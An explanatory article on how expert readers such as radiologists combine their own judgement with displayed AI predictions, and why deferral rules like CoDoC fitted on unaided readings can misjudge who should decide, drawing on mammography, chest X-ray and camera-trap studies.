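# How experts combine their own judgement with AI predictions they are shown, and what this does to deferral rules

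## Experts, shown predictions and deferral rules: the terms needed

Researchers in human-AI decision-making study how trained people and machine-learning models can share the work of judging cases, such as whether a scan shows disease, a post breaks a platform's rules, or a court can safely release a defendant before trial. Radiology is a common example. A radiologist might have to judge whether a chest X-ray shows an airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood. The radiologist may see only the image, or may also see a model's estimate next to it, such as a 70 per cent probability of opacity.

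Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two screens in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who gave their own probability for each condition on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The model had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays, and its only input was the image. Radiologists normally also have the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve what is unclear in the image. For example, an opacity is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. This extra information is the main argument for keeping a person involved even where the model reads images better than most people do.

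A hospital with such a model has four ways to get a reading. The radiologist can read alone, the model's output can be used as the diagnosis without a human reading, or the radiologist can see the model's prediction and make the final decision. The fourth way is for software to choose among these three for each case. In Agarwal and colleagues' formulation, the software uses the model's probability to pick the option that minimises the expected harm from wrong decisions, in dollars, plus the cost of the radiologist's time.

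The radiologist's *unaided judgement* is what she decides without seeing the prediction, and her *advised judgement* is what she decides after seeing it. The two can differ on the same X-ray, and the software that chooses who decides usually relies on data about unaided judgement.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a system that either answers a case itself or hands it to an expert, using data on how well the expert does. It grew out of rejection learning, in which a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) may abstain when its confidence is low and incurs a fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that when a model abstains, someone else often has to decide, and that person is better at some cases than others. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. If the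 doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the detector's answer, although a rule based only on the detector's confidence would send those cases to the doctor.

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty for passing with the expert's error. Each training case adds the model's error to the loss if the model answers, and the expert's error if it passes. Rejection learning is the special case in which the expert is equally likely to err on every case.

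Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the set-up the form that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, still treat as the traditional one. A classifier h maps a case x to a label. A *deferral rule* r maps the same case to 0 (keep the classifier's answer) or 1 (send the case to the expert). Write y for the true label and m for the expert's label. The loss is

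L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. Only one of the two terms can count for any case, so the loss is just the share of cases on which whoever answered was wrong.

The best rule comes from taking one kind of case at a time. Suppose that among X-rays with a certain look, the most probable label is right 85 per cent of the time. Keeping the classifier's answer costs 15 errors in a hundred. If the expert is right on 80 per cent of such X-rays, deferring costs 20, and the system should keep the case. In general:

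defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x)

The rule defers to the expert when she is at least as likely as the classifier to be right, given x, the classifier's input. The expert may know more than x, but the rule can use that knowledge only through how often she is right, on average, in cases with the same x. If her time is costly, the loss can also include a consultation fee.

Developers have to estimate these probabilities from records that each contain the case, the true label and the expert's label. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as an extra label. For every record, training raises the score of the true label, and if the expert was right, it also raises the score of "defer". The only information training uses about the expert is whether their label m matched the true label y. Experts usually label the cases without seeing AI predictions, and the rule then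 learns the accuracy of their unaided judgement.

### The assumption of a fixed expert

This loss has no term for what the system displays. Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and the later versions mostly keep that description. This assumes that the expert gives the same answer to a case whether the system shows a prediction, shows nothing, or announces that it is passing the case on.

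That does not fit well with how people use these models. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, argue that in high-stakes work the model commonly sends a message and the human makes the final decision, partly because law and accountability may forbid a machine from making it. They write that decision as M(Z, A), where Z is what the human sees of the case and A is the message. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) makes the same change to the deferral framework by treating the expert as a function e(x, a) of the case and the advice, which reduces to the usual expert when a is "no advice". If a deferral rule relies on estimates of e(x, no advice) in a clinic where the screen does show advice, it compares the classifier with the wrong estimate of the expert and can assign cases wrongly. For example,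 if the advice were to raise the accuracy of the expert in the example above from 80 to 88 per cent, the rule would still leave to the classifier some X-rays that she now reads better than it does.

Even when the AI's prediction is hidden, an expert may not judge a deferred case as they would without AI, because they may know that the AI deferred it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests the "core assumption" that clinicians behave in such cases as if there were no AI. The mix of deferred cases can also affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3 per cent of the training images. When about a tenth of all images went to the expert, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rarer class. The researchers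 then asked 226 participants to sort 150 galaxy photographs each into smooth and non-smooth. People whose set was heavily lopsided did worse on its dominant class than people with a more balanced set. The participants were not experts, and the proposed explanation, that people distrust a long run of identical answers, comes from exploratory analysis. Still, the mix of cases, which a deferral rule influences, did change the accuracy that the rule takes as given.

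Experts' performance also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The change caused by displaying a prediction, at least, is fairly easy to measure.

### Switching rates

For judgements with a right and a wrong answer, two rates describe how a person responds to an AI's prediction. The *harmful switching rate*, a, is how often the person changes to the AI's answer when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The *helpful switching rate*, c, is how often the person changes to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Neither rate includes cases where the two agreed from the start, because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought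 the same (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*).

In a made-up example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist alone is right on 80 and the AI is right on 85. In this example, a is one third and c is one half.

| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | X-rays | Right after she sees the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 70 | 70 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 6.7 |
| wrong | right | 15 | 7.5 |
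| wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 |

She ends with about 84 right. If people keep answers that the AI shares, the general formula is

advised accuracy = unaided accuracy + c · P(person wrong, AI right) − a · P(person right, AI wrong)

The prediction helped her, but the AI alone would have done slightly better, by less than one X-ray. The pair therefore lacks *complementarity*, which means that person and AI together do better than either alone. If *a* were one fifth, she would reach 85.5 and the pair would have complementarity. A deferral rule that uses only her unaided score of 80 cannot distinguish these two cases.

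The rates in the example are plausible. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched about half the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Many papers give the same information under other names. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is c. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who was right keeps her answer when the advice is wrong, so in a two-answer task it equals 1 − a. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) has formulas for both, and for the switch fraction, which is the share of all initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the AI's answer. The switch fraction is a poor substitute for the other two, since someone who switches in 40 per cent of disagreements may be choosing well or badly.

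To compute a and c directly, an experimenter needs the person's first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a sequential protocol, where people answer, see the advice and answer again. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, so their numbers may not carry over to radiologists. When there is no first answer, the method in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group that never saw the AI. The share of the control group that disagrees with the AI on a case is the room for change, and the gap between the average decisions of the control group and the group that saw the AI is the change that happened. This gives a rate for the group, but it misses individual changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

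### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A radiologist puts the probability of an opacity at 40 per cent, the model predicts 60 per cent, and she settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the model's prediction, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

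Weight of advice comes from psychology experiments on advice-taking, in which people make an estimate, see someone else's and then estimate again. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system, and studies of AI advice use a model as the advisor. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the ratio's denominator is the difference between the two. For example, if someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 41 and gives a final answer of 43, the weight is 3.

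Whether 0.25 is a good weight to put on advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the expert. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the expert's errors divided by the sum of the two error variances. This gives 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and 0.25 only when the adviser's error variance is three times the expert's.

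### Bayes' rule in log-odds

For probabilities, the corresponding standard is Bayes' rule, which becomes a simple addition in log-odds. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The rule is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears when the condition is present than when it is absent. Suppose the radiologist's own reading gives a 20 per cent chance of opacity, which is odds of 1 to 4, or log odds of −1.39. The model's output appears six times as often in patients with an opacity as in patients without, and log 6 is 1.79. Adding the two gives log odds of about 0.41, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance.

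Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from this by putting a weight on each part:

log odds of her belief = b · (log likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d · (log-odds from her own information)

Under Bayes' rule, b = d = 1. *Automation bias* (b > d) is giving the AI's prediction too much weight relative to one's own information, and *automation neglect* (b < d) is giving it too little. In the example, with d at 1, the radiologist reaches 38 per cent if b is 0.5 and 79 per cent if b is 1.5. If both weights are 0.5, she reaches 55 per cent. This is neither bias, because she underuses both sources equally.

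The likelihood ratio has to be the ratio given what the radiologist has already seen. She and the model look at the same image, and both may be reacting to the same shadow. Among patients whose X-rays already look this way to her, the model's output might be only twice as common when there is an opacity as when there is not, and the right answer is then 33 per cent. If she still adds log 6, she counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues use the term *signal dependence neglect* for treating the prediction as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the expert has already seen. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler model of it under the older name, correlation neglect. There, a Bayesian gives both sources full weight only if they share no evidence; if they are equally informative and half of their evidence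 is common, each gets a weight of two thirds. Agarwal and colleagues find both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect in their radiologists.

The switching rates do not reveal any of these biases. Many researchers count every move to a wrong answer as over-reliance, so a perfect score requires a = 0 and c = 1, and the person would have to know which of the AI's answers are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer standard, the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. The radiologist who correctly raised her estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, and now reports an opacity, will be wrong for about four in ten such patients, but she was still right to switch if a missed opacity and a false alarm are equally bad.

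## Breast screening: a deferral rule estimated from readers who had not seen the AI

Breast screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms, and radiologists use the images, called mammograms, to decide whom to recall for further tests. In the UK two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle the case, while in the US one radiologist usually reads alone. Nearly all the women are healthy, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images, which makes screening an obvious place to try a deferral rule.

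Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built a deferral rule called CoDoC, which they described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

### How CoDoC decides who reads

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. A hospital usually cannot do that, because it buys its diagnostic AI as a finished product that regulators or the manufacturer will not let it alter. CoDoC does not change the product and uses only its confidence score z, which ranges from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). For each past case, the developers need the score, the clinician's opinion, and whether a biopsy or later follow-up found disease, but not the image.

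An operating point θ turns the score into an answer. Above θ the AI's answer is "disease" and below it "no disease". The developers also choose a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much they care about sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom the system catches) compared with specificity (the share of healthy women whom it correctly clears). CoDoC then looks for the rule that maximises

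λ · sensitivity + (1 − λ) · specificity

The past cases fall into four groups: cancers the clinician caught, cancers the clinician missed, healthy women the clinician cleared, and healthy women the clinician recalled. CoDoC estimates how the AI's scores are spread within each group. Here f(z, missed | cancer) is the density at score z of women whose cancer the clinician missed, as a share of all women with cancer, and the other groups are written the same way.

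At each score, CoDoC computes an advantage, which is how much the objective gains if the clinician answers in place of the AI. Above θ the AI would recall every woman, so the clinician makes a difference only by clearing some of them:

advantage(z) = (1 − λ) · f(z, cleared | healthy) − λ · f(z, missed | cancer)

Below θ the AI would clear every woman, so the clinician makes a difference only by recalling some:

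advantage(z) = λ · f(z, caught | cancer) − (1 − λ) · f(z, recalled | healthy)

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a band of scores just above θ holds 4 per cent of all healthy women and 6 per cent of all women with cancer. In past readings, clinicians cleared three quarters of the healthy women in this band and missed a third of the cancers. Deferring the band raises specificity by 3 points and lowers sensitivity by 2 points. With λ at 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the cases go to the clinician. With λ at 0.7, it is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and the AI decides them.

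An older approach, threshold search, tries many cut-offs on the score and keeps whichever does best on the records. Because cancers are rare, many cut-offs do equally well on the records, which provide no basis for choosing among them for new patients. CoDoC first smooths the four distributions by kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small bump and adds the bumps up. The edges of the deferral region are the scores where the smoothed advantage curve crosses zero. The developers pick the amount of smoothing by checking the resulting rules on held-out cases. On large datasets the two approaches gave nearly identical results, and on small ones smoothing did better on unseen cases.

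In the typical result, the AI clears women with very low scores, recalls women with very high ones, and defers to the clinician on those in between.

### Results on past readings

The main test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues ran one version of CoDoC that deferred to the first of the two UK readers and another that deferred to the full process of two readers and arbitration. They tuned each version for either sensitivity or specificity.

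| Who answers | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

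These are large gains for the amount of reading involved. When CoDoC deferred to the first reader, it needed 0.15 human readings per case at the specificity setting and 0.34 at the sensitivity setting. Deferring to two readers cut the total from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7. The headline claim is that CoDoC produces 25 per cent fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, while detecting cancers at the same rate. The specificities in the table give a somewhat smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent of healthy women.

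A second test used a different manufacturer's AI and American mammograms, each read by one radiologist. Specificity rose from 84.5 to 90.9 per cent with sensitivity unchanged at 96.7 per cent, and radiologists read about half as many cases. The test set had only about 30 cancers, though, so one more or one fewer missed cancer would shift sensitivity by over three percentage points.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays of nearly 24,000 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, with five commercial AI products. It improved specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5 points, but gave no useful improvement for the other two. To find out why, they let the rule use up to ten separate deferral regions and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Even with these advantages, it barely beat those two products. So for some products, no rule that uses only the AI's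 score can gain much from adding a radiologist, and a hospital can find this out from old records before it installs anything.

### What the clinicians in the records had seen

All the results above come from past readings. When CoDoC defers a case, the image goes to "a standard clinical workflow without diagnostic AI". Dvijotham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the clinician and the AI interpret each case independently. They note that this is approved practice in some settings, such as tuberculosis screening, but that in many others clinicians use the AI as an assistant. They leave how CoDoC would perform there to prospective research. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, likewise say that providers and manufacturers will have to understand how clinicians "interact differently with AI" before anyone brings the technology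 into practice.

The paper states the assumption openly, and its stress tests are otherwise thorough. They cover a hospital population that was new to the AI and readers whose opinions were not used to estimate the rule, and CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every individual UK reader. None of the tests changed whether the reader could see the AI's answer.

In the English records, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so the figures for two readers already reflect how second readers respond to human advice, but not how any reader responds to advice from the AI.

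CoDoC's estimates therefore suit a hospital that hides the AI's score from its radiologists, if we ignore any effect of knowing that the AI deferred the case. If the hospital shows the score, the error in the estimates depends on how much seeing it changes the radiologists' readings.

### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion on the screen

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the display had a large influence on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Next to each mammogram they saw a category that they believed came from an AI. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers choose when it would be wrong. Its suggestions were correct in all of the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next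 40.

| Mean experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right (%) | Correct when suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| 130 months | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right, so a hospital that checked only cases where its AI had been right would see almost no difference between the three groups. The least experienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The researchers scored this bias at 4.0 for the least experienced group, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Confidence may be part of the reason. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy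 a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill at BI-RADS ratings a two. Even the very experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

Someone who copied every suggestion in the last 40 cases would have scored 70 per cent. If the averages in the table refer to those 40 cases, the least experienced group scored about 62, the middle group about 64 and the most experienced about 71, so only the most experienced group did better than copying, and only slightly.

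The experiment has one serious gap for the purpose of deferral, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The 60-point drop among beginners is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, and their unaided accuracy lies somewhere in between. The suggestions helped them if they would have scored 50 per cent alone, but hurt them if they would have scored 70. The conditions were also artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study measures the response to purported advice and warns against applying its figures to practice.

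Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham led a pilot study, published in July 2026, that does include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers read the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The analysis covered 60 cases. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Readers also looked at those images slightly less often and for slightly shorter times.

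For 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. These must have been difficult images, since the readers had recalled most of these women unaided, and a mark with a low score may have reassured them. In one example the AI's marks carried scores of 35 and 10 per cent, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. So a reader's harmful switching rate can be very different for missed cancers and for false alarms, and a rule that weighs the two kinds of error differently, as CoDoC does through λ, needs both rates. The study was small, and every reader used the AI in the second round, so practice could account for some of the change.

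The most direct estimate of *a* comes from a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. In half of the altered cases, the radiologist committed to a reading before seeing the AI's answer. In 61 of those 180 readings, or 34 per cent, the radiologist revised a correct first reading towards the wrong answer. If some of the 180 first readings were already wrong, *a* is higher than 34 per cent. The rate was 38 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and 28 per cent among the most experienced. When the AI's answer came first, radiologists followed its wrong answer in 36 per cent of cases, so committing to a reading beforehand protected them very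 little.

Adding heatmaps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates roughly in half, although the heatmap phase came last. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these rates are poor estimates of how often radiologists are misled in real screening. They are better evidence that *a* is well above zero for specialists and that the design of the display can change it.

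### When the rule picks the wrong reader

A simple model shows what such switching does to a deferral rule. Take a task with two possible answers. The expert is right with probability p_H when unaided, the AI is right with probability p_A, and their errors are independent. The earlier formula for advised accuracy then becomes

advised accuracy = p_H · p_A + p_H · (1 − p_A) · (1 − a) + (1 − p_H) · p_A · c

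The three terms cover the cases where both the reader and the AI are right, where only the reader is right and she keeps her own answer, and where only the AI is right and she switches to its answer. A rule fitted on unaided readings compares the reader's unaided accuracy, p_H, with the AI's accuracy, p_A. It should instead compare her accuracy after seeing the AI's answer with p_A.

When the two switching rates are equal (a = c), the formula reduces to p_H + a · (p_A − p_H), so the expert's accuracy moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's, up or down. If she is right 80 per cent of the time alone, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and both rates are 0.5, she reaches 75 per cent. She is still more accurate than the AI, so the rule correctly sends her the case, but deferring gains 5 points rather than the 10 estimated from the records. If deferral must gain at least 7 points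 to justify her time, it is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose an expert uses advice well, with p_H = 0.65, p_A = 0.70, a = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The three terms are 0.455, 0.156 and 0.196, so the advised expert is right 80.7 per cent of the time. The rule compares 65 per cent with 70 per cent and gives the case to the AI. This loses nearly 11 points of accuracy on these cases, and the loss goes undetected because cases that the AI keeps produce no new data about what the expert would have done with them.

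Suppose an expert uses the AI's advice badly, with p_H = 0.75, p_A = 0.70, a = 0.6 and c = 0.3. The terms are 0.525, 0.09 and 0.0525, so the expert's accuracy when shown the AI's prediction is 66.8 per cent. The rule defers to the expert because 75 per cent is higher than 70. The resulting readings are less accurate than the AI's alone, and much less accurate than the same expert's would be without the AI's prediction.

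Cases where both are right contribute equally to the two sides of the comparison, so they cancel. The advised expert beats the AI exactly when

P(only the expert right) · (1 − a) > P(only the AI right) · (1 − c)

The unaided rule makes the same comparison without the two factors in brackets. These factors cancel when *a* = *c*, which is why the ranking does not change in the first example. When *a* and *c* are far apart, the ranking can flip, most easily at scores where the expert and the AI are about equally accurate. Those scores are at the edges of CoDoC's deferral region.

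Independence is a strong assumption, because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose that the expert and the AI are both right 5 percentage points more often than independence implies, and both wrong 5 points more often. They then disagree less often, so showing the AI's prediction changes the expert's accuracy less. With the AI shown, accuracy is 77.7 per cent instead of 80.7 in the second example and 68.3 instead of 66.8 in the third, and the rule still makes the wrong choice in both.

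Another assumption is that *a* and *c* are the same on deferred cases as elsewhere, and there is some reason to doubt it. CoDoC defers the cases on which the AI is weak compared with the clinician, so a radiologist who bases her trust in the AI on its overall record will tend to trust it too much on these cases. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of all cases but only 60 per cent of deferred ones, where she is right on 75 per cent. If she switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, her accuracy on deferred cases falls to 67.5 per cent, and half of the gain from deferral is lost.

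One remedy is to collect new readings from clinicians who can see the AI's answer, and use them in place of the clinician's opinion in CoDoC's records. The rest of the calculation stays the same. This takes expert time, and a rule fitted this way still cannot hide the AI's answer in the third example. Newer methods choose the expert and the advice together.

### Retraining the classifier

CoDoC's diagnostic AI stays fixed, and Dvijotham and colleagues leave to future work any accuracy gained by training it jointly with the deferral rule. Joint training is the usual approach in learning to defer, but it makes the display problem worse. The loss L(h, r) ignores the classifier's errors on deferred cases, so training can lower its accuracy there to raise it elsewhere. This does no harm if those predictions stay hidden, but if they are displayed, the expert gets advice on the cases where training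 may have made the classifier less accurate. In the third example, if joint training lowered the AI's accuracy on deferred cases from 70 to 55 per cent, the advised expert's accuracy would fall from 66.8 to 58.9 per cent, with no change in her own skill or habits.

Even if a hospital has measured advised accuracy properly, the measurement may no longer hold after a model update, because the new version makes different errors and readers may trust it more or less than the old one. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. If the expert who uses advice well keeps the same switching rates, her accuracy rises from 80.7 to 84.8 per cent. If she trusts the new model so much more that *a* rises to 0.7 and *c* to 0.85, her accuracy falls to 79.7 per cent, slightly below both what she achieved with the old model and what the new model achieves alone. The right deferral rule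 depends on how the expert performs, which depends on what the classifier shows her, and joint training adjusts the classifier to suit the rule.

### Trials that test routing and display together

Prospective trials avoid the problem of fitting a deferral rule under one condition and deploying it in another, because they measure screening as patients would receive it. The largest, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that had reported results.

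According to Lund University, the AI both sorted the mammograms and supported the radiologists reading them. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score for every examination and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on the suspicious areas. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test the step in which CoDoC lets the AI answer alone.

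The trial's paper *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) covers the cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers, according to ecancer, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They are the best check on whether radiologists relaxed too much when the AI gave a low score, because a cancer missed for that reason would tend to turn up later as an interval cancer. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference, about 82 women against 93, is too small to establish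 a reduction, though some coverage described it as a 12 per cent reduction. The trial's claim is only that AI-supported screening was not inferior. Epocrates reports that sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 without, and that specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

These results are hard to explain by routing alone. No woman in the AI group was due more initial readings than she would have had in the other group, and most had one fewer. In the English records, a single unaided reader caught fewer cancers than two readers. Someone forecasting from unaided readings would therefore have expected the Swedish programme to find fewer cancers, but it found more. The extra detections probably came from how radiologists responded to the scores and marks, or from looking harder at examinations they knew to be high-risk. For the programme as a whole, the display seems to have done more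 good than harm.

That is a net result, so the readers may still have switched from a right answer to a wrong one in quite a few cases. The readers were also experienced. According to AJMC, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years in the job, and the experiments by Dratsch and Pesapane suggest that beginners would be easier to mislead. A programme that used newer readers, or a different AI, would need its own evidence.

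In another Swedish study, Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI that read independently, an arrangement closer to CoDoC's assumption. In 2023, AuntMinnie reported that the AI with one radiologist performed on a par with two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. MASAI and this study each compared a different way of using AI with ordinary double reading, so their results don't show whether a radiologist should see the AI's score before deciding. Answering that would take a trial in which the AI sorts the mammograms in the same way for everyone and only half of the radiologists see its scores and marks.

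## Wildlife photographs and hospital cases: telling people that the AI has deferred

Even if a hospital hides the AI's score, a radiologist may read a mammogram differently because she knows the AI deferred it. Two experiments have measured this effect. Members of the public looking for animals in photographs became more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred, but hospital clinicians who knew this became more likely to miss an illness and leave it untreated.

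### Looking for animals in photographs

Camera traps take a picture when something moves nearby. Conservationists use them to count animals, but heat and wind also set them off, and about seven pictures in ten are empty. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from the Snapshot Serengeti project, in which volunteers label what they see. *Selective prediction* covers any system in which an AI answers some cases and withholds its answer on others.

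Their AI gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. The deferral rule sends a picture to a person if its score falls between two cut-offs. The researchers chose the cut-offs by threshold search on past volunteer labels, with a limit on the share of deferred pictures. On those labels an individual volunteer was right 96.1 per cent of the time and the AI 97.2 per cent. A perfect rule that always picked whichever was right would have reached 99.4 per cent. The researchers chose to defer about 1 per cent of pictures, which they estimated would take at most three hours of human work a month instead of about 300.

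The AI is much less accurate on the deferred pictures than on the rest. In a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the rule deferred 1,297. The AI was right on 57.7 per cent of these and on 97.8 per cent of the others.

In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each labelled 80 pictures on which the AI had deferred. The researchers showed 20 of the pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. They did not tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80. They also chose the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half.

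| What participants saw with the picture | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4 |
| AI's prediction only | about 56.5 |
| Notice of deferral and AI's prediction | about 59 |
| Notice of deferral only | 61.9 |

The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. On average, the notice raised accuracy by about 3 points and the prediction lowered it by about 2.4. There was no sign that either effect depended on the other.

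The loss from showing the prediction came from the pictures that the AI had misclassified. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy on those pictures was 8.7 points lower than with no message, and on the pictures that the AI had classified correctly it was 5.1 points higher. People nevertheless switched to wrong predictions at about the same rate as to right ones. With no message, participants were right on about 66 per cent of the pictures that the AI had right, so a correct prediction could improve only the other 34 per cent of answers. They were right on about 51 per cent of the pictures that the AI had wrong, and a wrong prediction could change any of those answers for the worse. Dividing each change in accuracy by the share of answers that could change gives a helpful switching rate of about 0.15 and a harmful one of about 0.17. These are net rates for the group, since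 no participant answered the same picture twice. By the formula for advised accuracy, equal rates move people's accuracy towards the AI's, which here was no better than chance.

Once participants knew that the AI had deferred, a wrong prediction no longer pushed their accuracy below chance. They seem to have sensibly discounted it.

Participants who saw only the notice of deferral stayed at chance on pictures that the AI had misclassified, so the gain must have come from pictures that it had classified correctly. This matters for the real system, where the AI is right on more than half of the pictures it defers. If the experiment's results are reweighted to that mix, people with no message would be right on about 60 per cent of deferred pictures, compared with 57.7 for the AI alone, and people who saw only the notice would reach about 64. Most of the benefit of asking a person would then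 depend on telling them that the AI had deferred.

Every participant saw all four kinds of screen mixed together, so the condition with no message does not quite measure how people work alone. Someone who had just seen several deferral notices could reasonably assume that a picture without one was easy and look at it less carefully. Some of the 3.5-point gain may therefore reflect worse performance on the pictures without a notice. Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures also did the survey, and the notice helped both, though the other effects differed. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will carry over to other data, tasks or levels of expertise.

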